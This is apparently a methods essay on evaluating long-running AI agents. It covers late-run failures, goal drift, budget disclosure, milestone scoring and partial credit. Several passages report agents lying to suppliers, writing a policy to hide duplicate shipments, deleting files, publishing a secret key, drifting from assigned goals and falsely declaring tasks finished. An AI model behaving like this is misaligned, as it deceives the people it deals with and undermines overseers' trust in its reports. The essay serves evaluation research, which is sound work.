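| GPT-4o | 65 | 50% |
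| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73% |

The two Gemini models stopped after almost the same share of the run, but one lasted more than twice as many days. The two GPT models lasted about the same number of days, but their shares differ by 23 percentage points because GPT-4o's runs covered more days in total.

Step numbers are easier to relate to a limit than thirds of a run, but only runs that are still going contribute to the later steps, and those tend to be on harder tasks. The error rate can therefore rise with the step number because the mix of tasks changes. Dividing each run into thirds avoids this, because every run contributes to all three, but it groups step 8 of one run with step 150 of another. An evaluator who suspects that errors become more frequent within a run should compare the early and late steps of the same long runs.

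### From breakdowns to steady misconduct

In early 2025, long runs often ended in a breakdown. All the models that Backlund and Petersson tested had runs that went off course. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its stock as delivered when it hadn't arrived, and then couldn't fill the vending machine. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model tried to contact the FBI. A limit of 100 messages would have ended the run before any of this happened.

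The breakdowns weren't clearly linked to when the model's context filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

The best current models no longer break down like this. A run of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* covers a simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the leading models keep using their tools at a steady rate with no sign of decline. They may still manage a business worse than people do. In *MerchantBench*, a year-long simulation of an online shop, the best setup ended with 27.3% of the average net assets of human participants. But that gap could come from poor decisions in the first week as easily as from losing track of the task later.

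Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models still lied to suppliers, with examples from days 6, 200 and 303 of the year. On day 6, Claude Opus 5.5 told a supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35, so some of this behavior would show up in a short test. On day 200, it understated to a new supplier, by about 20%, the prices it had paid a distributor that had just closed. It also claimed to have dealt with that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, where one decision can affect every later delivery. Andon Labs chose these cases as illustrations and gives no rates by day, so they don't show whether lying became more common as the year went on.

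### Goal drift

Goal drift is a narrower kind of late behaviour, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. They then sent the agents news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but never told them to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

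The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost entirely to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all four models drifted to some extent. In another part of the study, the agents pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to the original one. They drifted more when the temporary phase had lasted longer. Because the researchers set the length of that phase, this is fairly direct evidence that a longer history can change behavior.

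*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. But when given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift. The content of the history may therefore matter more than its length. Evaluators could test for this inexpensively by starting some runs from a recorded history that contains mistakes, instead of waiting for the agent to make one.

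*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall task, for example when an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needed. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from the later context, from binding drift, in which the goal is still there but the agent loses track of what the goal refers to. Repeating the goal at every step should help with commitment drift but may do little for binding drift.

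### When the agent knows its limit

A limit may also change an agent's behaviour before the agent reaches it. An agent could rush, submit early or skip its checks when its context shows that it is running short, and an evaluator would then observe behaviour caused by the limit. Some harnesses disclose limits on purpose. One prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a token budget, a notice that the agent will be told what remains after each step, and an instruction to plan each step's token use in advance.

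In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of telling an agent its budget. An open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repaired 136 short Python programs, with four runs per program under each of five conditions. The cap of 1,532 tokens was enough for about two attempts.

| Condition | Runs that fixed the program |
|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% |
| Cap stated but not enforced | 76.5% |
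| Cap enforced, prompt unchanged | 53.5% |
| Cap enforced, unrelated sentence in the prompt | 60.7% |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% |

Enforcing the cap lowered the success rate by 20 points. Stating the cap in the prompt appears to recover 4.4 of those points, but an unrelated sentence of the same length recovered 7.2. The difference between the two is −2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +0.7. In a smaller test, a countdown after every turn made no clear difference either. The stated number seems to have had little effect on the model. When the prompt stated a cap that the harness did not enforce, 121 of 544 runs reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, compared with 136 when the prompt stated no cap.

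This is good evidence that disclosure doesn't help much on short repair tasks with a model of this kind, but weak evidence about rushing or skipped checks. The harness tested every attempt automatically, so the agent had no checks of its own to skip, and the researchers measured success and spending, not how the agent behaved. A stronger model on a task lasting several hours would have much more opportunity to plan around a limit, and Nabi and colleagues say their result may not hold in that case.

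To plan around a limit, an agent also has to know roughly how much more budget it needs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that agents are poor at estimating this. They recorded runs without a budget constraint, then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time. At every turn, the model had to give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of five frontier models and four environments, the models underestimated what they needed more often than they overestimated it. Task performance was only weakly related to the quality of these estimates.

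In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. Their forecasts dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. The models made these estimates on replayed histories, so the results don't show how an agent reacts when a real limit approaches. Still, it seems unlikely that agents ration their budget carefully from the start, and if they rush at all, they may do it near the end.

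Lin and colleagues also tried stopping each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Stopping early may be a sensible way to save money, but it is a bad idea when looking for late behavior because it cuts short the runs that are going worst.

Agents can also react to limits they haven't been told about. The agents that deleted files as their context or disk filled up had noticed the shortage from the environment alone. Evaluators should therefore record both what the prompt says about limits and what the agent can observe about its remaining time, tokens and storage. To test whether disclosing a limit changes behaviour, they need to compare runs under the same limit, where one prompt states the limit and the other has a neutral sentence in its place.

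### Testing for late behavior

The intended use should determine how long the test runs are. If customers will let an agent work for 2,000 steps, some test runs have to last that long, which requires longer tasks as well as a higher step limit. Few benchmarks come close. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) listed 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the slide. For actions that depend on an earlier stage, the evaluator should also record which stages each run reached, since an agent that never finds a password can't show what it would do with it.

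Evaluators should report the number of steps observed as well as the number of runs, and how many runs were still going at later points. Suppose an evaluator makes 60 runs with a limit of 2,000 steps and sees no incident. Forty runs finish at step 200, and the other 20 continue to the limit. The total is 48,000 steps, but only 20 runs provide evidence about behaviour after step 500. With 95% confidence, the chance of an incident between steps 500 and 2,000 in a run that lasts that long could still be as high as 14%. If all 60 runs had reached the limit, the upper bound would be 4.9%.

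The 40 runs that finished had no incidents. The harness stopped the other 20 at step 2,000, so they are censored and count as incident-free only up to that step. Counting them as safe is the opposite mistake from counting every unfinished run as a failure. The evaluator should replace "no incidents in 60 runs" with "no incidents in 48,000 steps, with 20 runs stopped at step 2,000".

Someone also has to read the trajectories from beginning to end. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project. Checking only the end of a run isn't enough either, because the final step looked correct by itself in about 84% of the failed software engineering and command-line runs that Rahman and colleagues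 examined.

Reading thousands of long trajectories by hand is impractical, and the automatic alternatives all miss things. A keyword search would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions in the same study. None of six frontier models could find the first mistake in more than a third of the flawed software engineering or command-line runs. Models are better at judging whether a run contains any mistake, but they differ a lot. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed software engineering runs and Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%, though about two in five of the runs GPT-5.5 flagged had no mistake.

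For rare and harmful actions, Kirgis and colleagues recommend minimizing missed cases, because people can check a small number of alarms by hand. That favors using an oversensitive judge like GPT-5.5 for the first pass and having people read whatever it flags. These readers need to know what the agent could see at each point, especially after compaction. Andon Labs, for example, counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

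## Dividing a task into milestones and scoring them

Evaluators who record which stages each run reached can also give credit for those stages. The score can then distinguish between two agents that both failed the task, but it depends on how the evaluators divide the task, what they check and how they weight the parts.

### From a task to a list of checks

Construction starts with a list of the results that the task requires. Suppose a larger version of the login task has five:

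1. The login page rejects an empty password.
2. The login page rejects a missing password.
3. The security log records blocked attempts.
4. The project contains a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.
5. The five other ways to log in, such as the mobile app, no longer have the flaw.

A milestone should be a result rather than an action. "Opens the login file" would be a poor milestone, because an agent can open the file without making progress. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) uses a language model to write checklists for existing benchmarks. Each item must apply to every valid solution, not repeat another item, and quote the task instructions word for word. The quotation makes an agent less likely to lose marks over a requirement that isn't in the instructions.

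Each result then needs a check. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues use three kinds: yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a service responds; graded measurements, such as how closely a reproduced figure matches the original; and success rates over repeated trials, such as the share of game levels won. Most of the credit comes from hidden tests that generate harder inputs, since an agent could otherwise write code that handles only the examples it can see.

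The evaluators also have to decide whether the order of the milestones matters. On the login task it usually doesn't, because an agent can repair the log before or after the login page. Order matters when the wrong order is itself a failure, such as paying an invoice before anyone has approved it. The grader then needs timestamps or a record of the agent's actions.

The next step is to test the grader. A correct solution should get full marks, and Li and colleagues require their reference solution to score exactly 1.0. Nearly correct solutions tend to reveal more of the grader's faults. On the login task, an agent could block every login, which would satisfy the first two items without solving the task. The grader therefore has to try a valid password too. But valid passwords already work in the untouched project, so a sixth milestone for them would give credit to an agent that did nothing.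 It is better to set the whole score to zero if a valid password fails, which is how *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, treats mandatory requirements. Running the grader on the untouched project is a quick way to find credit that agents would get for doing nothing.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes a more thorough procedure for its 108 long desktop tasks. A coding agent writes tests for the grader, two people independently complete the task, and several frontier agents then attempt it. The reviewers look for correct solutions that lose marks over harmless formatting differences, and for ways to earn credit without doing the work. For example, a grader that checks only the waypoints of "the shortest walking route" would accept a driving route.

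Trial runs like these lead to changes in the milestones, so they shouldn't also count as results. Evaluators who adjust the list after seeing the scored runs could add or drop the milestone that separates two models. Qin and colleagues freeze each checklist before anyone scores a run with it.

Dividing tasks into milestones and scoring them takes a lot of work. The 175 office tasks in *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), set in a simulated software company, took about 3,000 person-hours to create, or about 17 per task, including the data and setup scripts.

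### Weights and the total score

If subtask *k* has score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1 and weight *w*ₖ, the score for the task is

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ.

Suppose an agent achieves the first two results on the login task. The grader makes four break-in attempts, and the log records two. The agent has written no new test and has not changed the other five ways to log in. Its subtask scores are 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. With equal weights, *R* = 2.5/5 = 0.50. If the last subtask has weight 3 because most users log in through the app, *R* = 2.5/7, or about 0.36.

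Other scoring rules give the same run different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.5/5 | 0.50 |
| Count only subtasks achieved in full | 2/5 | 0.40 |
| Last subtask has weight 3 | 2.5/7 | 0.36 |
| Pool all the individual checks | 4/12 | 0.33 |
| Half for progress, half for completion | 0.5 × 2.5/5 + 0 | 0.25 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |

Pooling gives the most weight to whichever subtask has the most checks. Here, five of the 12 checks cover the other ways to log in, although nobody chose that weight. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, reports a pooled score alongside two that average over checkpoints, and notes that pooling favors complex checkpoints. Splitting one result into three equally weighted milestones also gives that result more weight, so using equal weights is still a decision about importance.

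Li and colleagues weight subtasks equally by default but give the final goal more weight when necessary. Xu and colleagues assigned points by importance, and someone who had not written the task checked that the points were consistent.

TheAgentCompany, published in December 2024, was an early attempt to reward progress while still giving completion substantial weight. Its formula gives half the score for the share of points earned and the other half only if the agent passes every checkpoint. An agent with 90% of the points therefore scores 0.45, while one that finishes scores 1. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3%. This implies that it earned an average of about 48% of the points across all tasks and about 26% on tasks it didn't finish. The completion bonus keeps the score closer to the completion rate, but the score still mixes the share of tasks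 finished with the share of points earned. Reporting the two separately would be clearer.

### Current designs compared

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepRed, which scores agents on ten cybersecurity exercises using checkpoints taken from a public write-up of each exercise's solution. The table compares DeepRed with four other designs.

| Design | Milestones | Evidence | Grader | Main results reported |
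|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 27.25 checkpoints per task on average | Final state, in any order | Mostly programs | Completion rate and average score |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | A small set of subtasks per task | Final state | Programs | Share of tasks with *R* of at least 0.95, and average *R* |
| The Last Ones | 32 steps in one exercise | Steps completed | Programs | Average steps and full completions |
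| DeepRed | Checkpoints along one path | Summary of the run's log | Language model | Average share of checkpoints |
| Checklists of Qin and colleagues | 4 to 15 items per task | Log, with the official result added afterwards | Language model | Share of decided items satisfied |

A milestone grader doesn't have to give the agent hints. McFadyen and colleagues note that on The Last Ones, the harness reported to models whether they had finished the exercise but not how many steps they had completed.

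### Final state or history

Checking the final state lets agents do a task in any way they choose. OSWorld 2.0 compares the final desktop with all of a task's checkpoints at once, so an agent that fills in a form before collecting the receipts gets the same credit as one that collects the receipts first.

However, an agent can reach a correct final state through unacceptable conduct. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, *OSWORLD 2.0* found that agents bypassed the user-visible interface on about a third of tasks. In one run, an agent uploaded a code project as asked but also published a secret key stored in one of its files. The benchmark checks separately for such side effects on a subset of its tasks. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests personal assistants over long periods, instead includes some of the run's history in the score. Besides the final state, it checks whether the agent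 called the right tools with the right arguments and whether its work stayed consistent between stages.

Scoring from the log alone has the opposite problem, because the log may not show whether the result works. When Qin and colleagues asked people to rate progress from logs, runs that had officially passed averaged 8.86 out of 10 and failed runs averaged 7.88. The problem was worse on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software bugs. The judge could not decide 42.1% of checklist items there, and in 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run, both runs got the same score. Many bug reports describe the symptom, and only the official tests show whether the fix is correct.

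Qin and colleagues therefore add the official result to the checklist as one more item. A failed run that appears to satisfy all nine original items then scores 9/10 instead of 1. This stops a failed run from getting a perfect score, but the penalty shrinks as the checklist gets longer. With four original items, the same failure would score 4/5.

A final-state grader can also run several times during an attempt, which provides some history without relying on the log. This lets it detect when an agent undoes its earlier progress.

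### Programs and models as judges

A scoring program gives the same verdict every time, but some results are hard to check with a program, such as whether an email suits its recipient. OSWorld 2.0 uses language models as judges for 11.53% of its total score and never for more than half of any task's score. The models answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall grade. The developers accept a judge's instructions only if several models apply them accurately to examples of correct work and of mistakes that resemble it.

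Breaking a judgment into checklist items seems to help. Qin and colleagues compared checklist scores with single 0-to-10 ratings from the same judge model. The checklist scores agreed with people's preferences between two runs 73% of the time, compared with 61% for the single ratings. But when the researchers took 218 items the judge had marked as satisfied and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible wrong value, the judge still marked 22% of them as satisfied.

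A judge also needs the option to abstain when it can't tell whether an item was achieved. Qin and colleagues allow this and leave those items out of the denominator. Treating them as failures would have increased the gap between passing and failing runs from 0.338 to 0.445, but they rejected this because missing evidence doesn't show failure. The drawback is that two runs of the same task can be scored on different items, so Qin and colleagues also report the share of items decided.

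DeepRed's judge reads summaries of the logs, which are too long to evaluate directly. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured agreement with human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pairs of human raters reached 0.78. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, agreement was 0.72 when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the summaries, 0.38 when GPT 4.1 Nano did and −0.26 when Grok 4.1 Fast did. An evaluator who validated only the judge would have missed most of this variation. The best combination of judge and summarizer agrees with human raters nearly as well as they agree with each other, and it takes minutes per run, whereas an experienced rater takes up to an hour.

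When models have similar scores, even small differences between judges can change which one ranks first. On *Bank-World*'s multi-turn tasks, Claude Opus had the highest average score with a GPT model as judge, but Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566 with Opus as judge. Opus had the highest rate of full passes under both judges. The differences between the models were inconclusive, so it is safest to treat them as tied.

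### One reference path or several

Milestones taken from one solution can penalize an agent that finds another. DeepRed's checkpoints follow a single path through each exercise, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues report that each exercise has only one. They acknowledge that a write-up may skip steps or describe only one of several paths, and they recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each path when there are several.

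Suppose a task has two routes, one with four milestones and one with six, and the routes share no milestones. An agent that completes three of the six is halfway to the goal, but a grader that checks only the four-milestone route gives it zero. The evaluator should score each route separately and keep the higher score, so that this agent gets 0.5 and any complete solution gets 1. If all ten milestones were in one list, an agent that finished by the shorter route would score only 0.4.

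A reference solution that scores 1.0 shows only that the grader accepts that solution. This is one reason to have other people and agents attempt the task during testing, as in OSWorld 2.0. Qin and colleagues go further by withholding the reference solution from the model that writes the checklist. But the model is still given the official tests, so the checklist can inherit any bias in those tests towards a particular approach.

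### Averages and thresholds

An average uses every partial score, while a threshold turns each one back into a pass or a fail. A threshold below 1 can excuse a trivial fault, but how much it excuses depends on how finely the evaluators divided the task. With *K* equally weighted yes-or-no milestones, an agent that misses one scores 1 − 1/*K*, which reaches 0.95 only if *K* is at least 20. The 0.95 threshold in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench would therefore allow one miss on a task with 27 such milestones and none on a task with five. When a task has only a few subtasks, the threshold mostly excuses small shortfalls on graded measurements or on checks with little weight.

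On that benchmark, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 1.0 halved the average pass rate from 6.4% to 3.2%, and the best model, Grok 4.5, passed nine tasks instead of 13.

An average score can hide large differences between runs. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and finished the whole exercise in three of ten attempts. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore comes from the runs it finished, and the average of 22 doesn't describe either group of runs well. Reporting the number of full completions alongside the average, as the institute did, lets readers see this difference.

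### What partial credit recovers

No agent completed any of DeepRed's ten exercises in preliminary tests, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given every model a zero. In the main experiment, average checkpoint completion ranged from 5% for Nemotron-3 Nano to 35% for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Partial scores separated the top models from the bottom ones, but not the four in the middle, which averaged between 20% and 22% with overlapping ranges.

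In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 62.8% of runs made some progress but did not pass. Of these, 90 scored at least 0.75, nearly twice the number of passes. Partial credit also separates some of the ten models that tied with no perfect scores. Two of them, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, averaged 0.25 and 0.10, and Kimi K2.6's best score on a task was 0.94. The models with one pass at the 0.95 threshold had averages from 0.27 to 0.32, which is probably too narrow a range to rank them. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 46 tasks has a standard error of about 0.04.

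Partial credit can also measure progress on longer tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task longer than 163 minutes, although partial scores on those tasks remained high. A completion rate can't show whether a new model has improved on those tasks until the model finishes one.

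A list of milestones can also show what went wrong. In one Terminal-Bench task that Qin and colleagues scored, an agent had to publish a small software package on a local server. The run failed but met four of the six milestones. The package had the right name, version and contents, but the agent had not built a distributable file or started the server.

Changes in partial scores take more care to interpret. Qin and colleagues also compared matched runs in which agents did or did not have written instructions for a type of task. Among the 879 pairs in which both runs failed, the score with instructions was more than 0.10 higher in 20.9% and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. Rescoring noise was only about 0.037, but that doesn't include variation in the agent's work between attempts. Random variation would also produce nearly equal shares of gains and losses, so measuring the effect of the instructions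 would require repeated runs under each condition.

### What the successor benchmark changed

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., October 2026) revised the benchmark and tested 15 models. It kept the 46 tasks, repaired faults in them and added 31. It also doubled the time limit to three hours and ran the grader every 30 minutes. The average score rose from 0.29 at the first check to 0.43 at the end. The repeated checks give a budget curve for partial credit, which a single final grade couldn't provide.

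When a grader runs partway through an attempt, the files it leaves behind can affect a later check or reveal hidden tests to the agent. Li and colleagues therefore kept the grader separate from the agent's processes, cleared the grader's files before the agent resumed, and checked successful runs for access to hidden material. They also fixed three faults that had stopped some tasks from producing scores, and reran the affected attempts.

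When an agent declares a task finished, the new harness checks the work and lets the agent continue if the work fails the check. In the first version, agents sometimes failed a nearly complete task by stopping early. The new scores depend less on whether an agent can tell that it has finished, so they aren't directly comparable with the old scores, even on the original tasks.

Thirty of the new tasks ask the agent to reproduce the behavior of a scientific or engineering program from examples. The agent sees six examples, and the grader holds back three others. Runs earn partial credit on a six-stage ladder. Average scores on these tasks were 0.221 with all-or-nothing grading and 0.653 on the ladder. If every passing run earned full credit on the ladder, the failed runs averaged about 0.55 on it.

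Li and colleagues conclude that grading only the outcome discards a lot of progress. That is plausible, but easy early stages would also produce a large gap. Scoring a deliberately trivial solution would help show how much of the 0.55 reflects real work.

Partial credit can't distinguish between models when none of them makes much progress on a task. Of the 77 tasks, 24 went unsolved by any model, and on nine of those no model scored above 0.2.

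## Testing whether partial credit predicts completion

Evaluators who give partial credit to unfinished runs usually assume that a run with more credit at the limit had a better chance of finishing. If that were true, they could save money by using a short limit instead of a long one. The assumption is reasonable for two runs of the same agent on the same task, but much less safe for comparing agents, because credit measures the work an agent has done and completion also depends on how much work is left.

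### A higher score with fewer completions

Suppose a task has five equally weighted stages that an agent must pass in order, and the agent earns no more credit once it fails a stage. Agent A is very good at the early stages and bad at the last one. Agent B is equally good at all five.

| Stage | A's chance of passing it | A's runs that get past it | B's chance of passing it | B's runs that get past it |
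|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 95.0% | 0.70 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 90.3% | 0.70 | 49.0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 81.2% | 0.70 | 34.3% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 65.0% | 0.70 | 24.0% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 6.5% | 0.70 | 16.8% |

An agent's average partial score is the mean of its "get past it" column, and its completion rate is the last entry in that column. A has a higher average partial score than B (0.68 versus 0.39) but completes fewer of its runs (6.5% versus 16.8%).

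An early limit makes this worse. Suppose A takes 10 minutes per stage and B takes 20. A 100-minute limit gives both time for all five stages. With a 40-minute limit, A can attempt four stages and B only two, so their averages are 0.66 and 0.24. A's lead grows from 0.29 to 0.42, and A no longer reaches the one stage it usually fails. Among runs still on track at 40 minutes, A's have 0.8 credit and a 10% chance of finishing, while B's have 0.4 credit and a 34% chance (0.7³).

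On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model hy4's slow start was also a poor guide to how many tasks it would finish. Li and colleagues found that a one-hour limit would have ranked it ninth by tasks solved, whereas it came fourth with three hours. Its typical solution took 58 steps, ten fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but each step took 141 seconds.

A bonus for completion helps only if it is large enough. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for training agents, scores each run 1 for success or 0 for failure, then adds *c* times the progress made since the start of the run. Every success on a task therefore scores higher than every failure on it, but the agent with fewer successes can still have the higher average. In the five-stage example, this happens to A whenever *c* is above about 0.36. TheAgentCompany's formula, which gives half the score for progress and half for completion, is equivalent to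 *c* = 1 and puts A ahead by 0.37 to 0.28.

The average score also doesn't determine the completion rate. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move four objects. If it lifts all four but places none, it scores 0.64 without completing anything, and a mixture of perfect and zero-score runs could have the same average. With five equal stages, a failed run scores at most 0.8, so if the average score is *S*, the completion rate can be anywhere from 5*S* − 4 (or zero, if that is negative) to *S*. A's average of 0.68 could therefore come with any completion rate from 0% to 68%.

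### How well partial and full scores agree

On the original Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, models' average scores and the number of tasks they passed have a rank correlation of 0.74, but this is weaker evidence for partial credit than it seems. Both rankings come from the same runs, and each pass adds at least 0.95 to a model's total score, so some agreement is automatic. The runs also had a 90-minute limit, so the correlation can't show whether models with more partial credit would have passed more tasks with more time.

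Li and colleagues report that timed-out runs averaged between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, which suggests that many were far from finished. The 90 near-misses (runs that scored at least 0.75 without passing) outnumber the 50 passes, and Li and colleagues expect near-misses to be an early sign of progress, appearing before a model's pass rate rises. They may be right, but this assumes the missing credit is no harder to earn than the rest. Most of the credit on this benchmark comes from hidden tests with harder inputs, so a run that scores 0.9 may be missing the part the agent cannot do. Kimi K2.6 had five near-misses and no passes, which could mean either that it is close to passing or that it cannot do the remaining part.

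The same partial credit should also lead to different predictions depending on whether the agent ran out of time or chose to stop. A run that timed out at 0.92 might have finished with another ten minutes, but extra time would not help a run that the agent had already ended. Li and colleagues call near-misses that agents ended voluntarily "false finishes" and count 14 of them, including a database task that Kimi K2.7 Code ended at 0.92.

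Agents differ widely in when they stop. Kimi K2.7 Code's voluntary exits averaged 0.51 and Kimi K2.6's averaged 0.11. On the second version of the benchmark, where a wrong claim of completion doesn't end the run, Li and colleagues found that 92% of claims came from runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes and averaged 24 claims per failed run. If the harness had ended each run at the first claim, many of these runs would have stopped almost immediately.

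Agents seem more likely to stop too early on larger workloads. *SkillHorizon* (2026) builds long tasks by combining shorter ones. Agents completed an average of 90.4% of local goals at the smallest workload but only 46.8% at the largest. As workloads grew, a larger share of the failures came from agents that gave a final answer with less than a quarter of the goals done and more than half of their tool allowance unused. High credit on a small version of a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent will finish a large one.

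Partial and full scores agree less on a benchmark for software development. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 98 development goals in seven open-source projects, and each agent builds on its own earlier code. The partial score combines the share of required tests the agent fixes with the share of its changes to test results that are improvements. A goal counts as resolved only if all its tests pass, including those that passed before.

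| Agent | Partial score | Goals resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands | 38.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT 5.3-Codex in OpenHands | 26.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 13.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro resolved the most goals with a middling partial score, while Sonnet 4.6 came third on partial score and 12th on goals resolved. Across all 15 published combinations of model and harness, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.54. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, since the gap between 8.5% and 13.4% is only about five goals. But the same noise would affect anyone using the partial score to choose the agent most likely to finish.

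### Predicting completion by multiplying stage results

In the five-stage example, each agent's completion rate equals the product of its five stage probabilities. The average misleads because it combines those probabilities in a way that has little to do with finishing. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the product as a prediction and measuring how far real runs depart from it.

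The evaluator first divides the task into stages, each with a condition that a grader can check. For each stage *i*, the evaluator starts the agent many times from a clean checkpoint, in which all earlier stages are correctly done, and records its success rate *q*ᵢ. If every stage is necessary and there is one path through them, the predicted completion rate is

*P*(expected) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₖ.

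The evaluator then measures the real completion rate, *P*(observed), in runs of the whole task from the start. The horizon residual is

Γ = ln(*P*(expected) / *P*(observed)).

In the paper's example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time from a clean checkpoint, so its predicted completion rate is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the agent completes 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41, which means it finishes about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual near zero means the agent fails the long task about as often as the stage results imply. A negative residual means the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it fixes earlier mistakes.

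The estimate is noisy when few full runs succeed. In Peng and colleagues' approximate variance formula, each success rate *p* measured in *m* independent trials contributes (1 − *p*)/(*mp*). With 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, the standard error in the example is about 0.45, so a 95% interval for the residual is roughly 0.5 to 2.3. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the full runs, because only about five of them succeed. Extra money is therefore better spent on full runs than on more checkpoint trials.

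For a benchmark with several tasks, the evaluator has to multiply the stage pass rates within each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent always passes both stages of one task and passes each stage of another with probability 0.2. Its expected completion rates are 100% and 4%, which average 52%. Averaging each stage over the two tasks first gives 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

The *ChainSWE* benchmark (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making this comparison. It contains 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all of them three bugs long. In one mode, the agent starts each bug from code that has the official fixes for the earlier bugs. In another, it continues from its own earlier fixes, even if they were wrong. The table averages results across seven models and three ways of managing context.

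| Result | Official earlier fixes | Agent's own earlier fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 58.9% | 36.5% |
| Third bugs fixed (three-bug chains) | 65% | 22% |
| Whole chains fixed | 20.0% | 17.0% |

The share of bugs fixed, a form of partial credit, fell by 22 percentage points when agents had to build on their own work, but the share of whole chains fixed fell by only three. This is probably because an early failure damages the code for later bugs, but the chain can no longer count as complete whether or not those bugs are fixed. Agents fixed the third bug in 22% of chains and all the bugs in 17%, which supports this explanation because it means that in most chains where they fixed the third bug, they had also fixed the first two.

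With official fixes, each bug is a separate run from a clean state, so the 20.0% is already an estimate of the product of the stage success rates. This gives a rough estimate of the residual, ln(20.0/17.0) ≈ 0.16, far below the 1.41 in the four-repair example. The benchmark also grades with tests inherited from pull requests. An audit cited by Peng and colleagues found that such tests disagreed with a judge on 32.4% of runs, which is enough to obscure a small residual.

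Jin and colleagues consider whole-chain accuracy less informative, because one missed bug fails the chain. They are right if the goal is to study how errors spread. Under their simplest setup, 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same model could fix from clean code. But anyone who predicted completion from the drop in bugs fixed would have been far too pessimistic.

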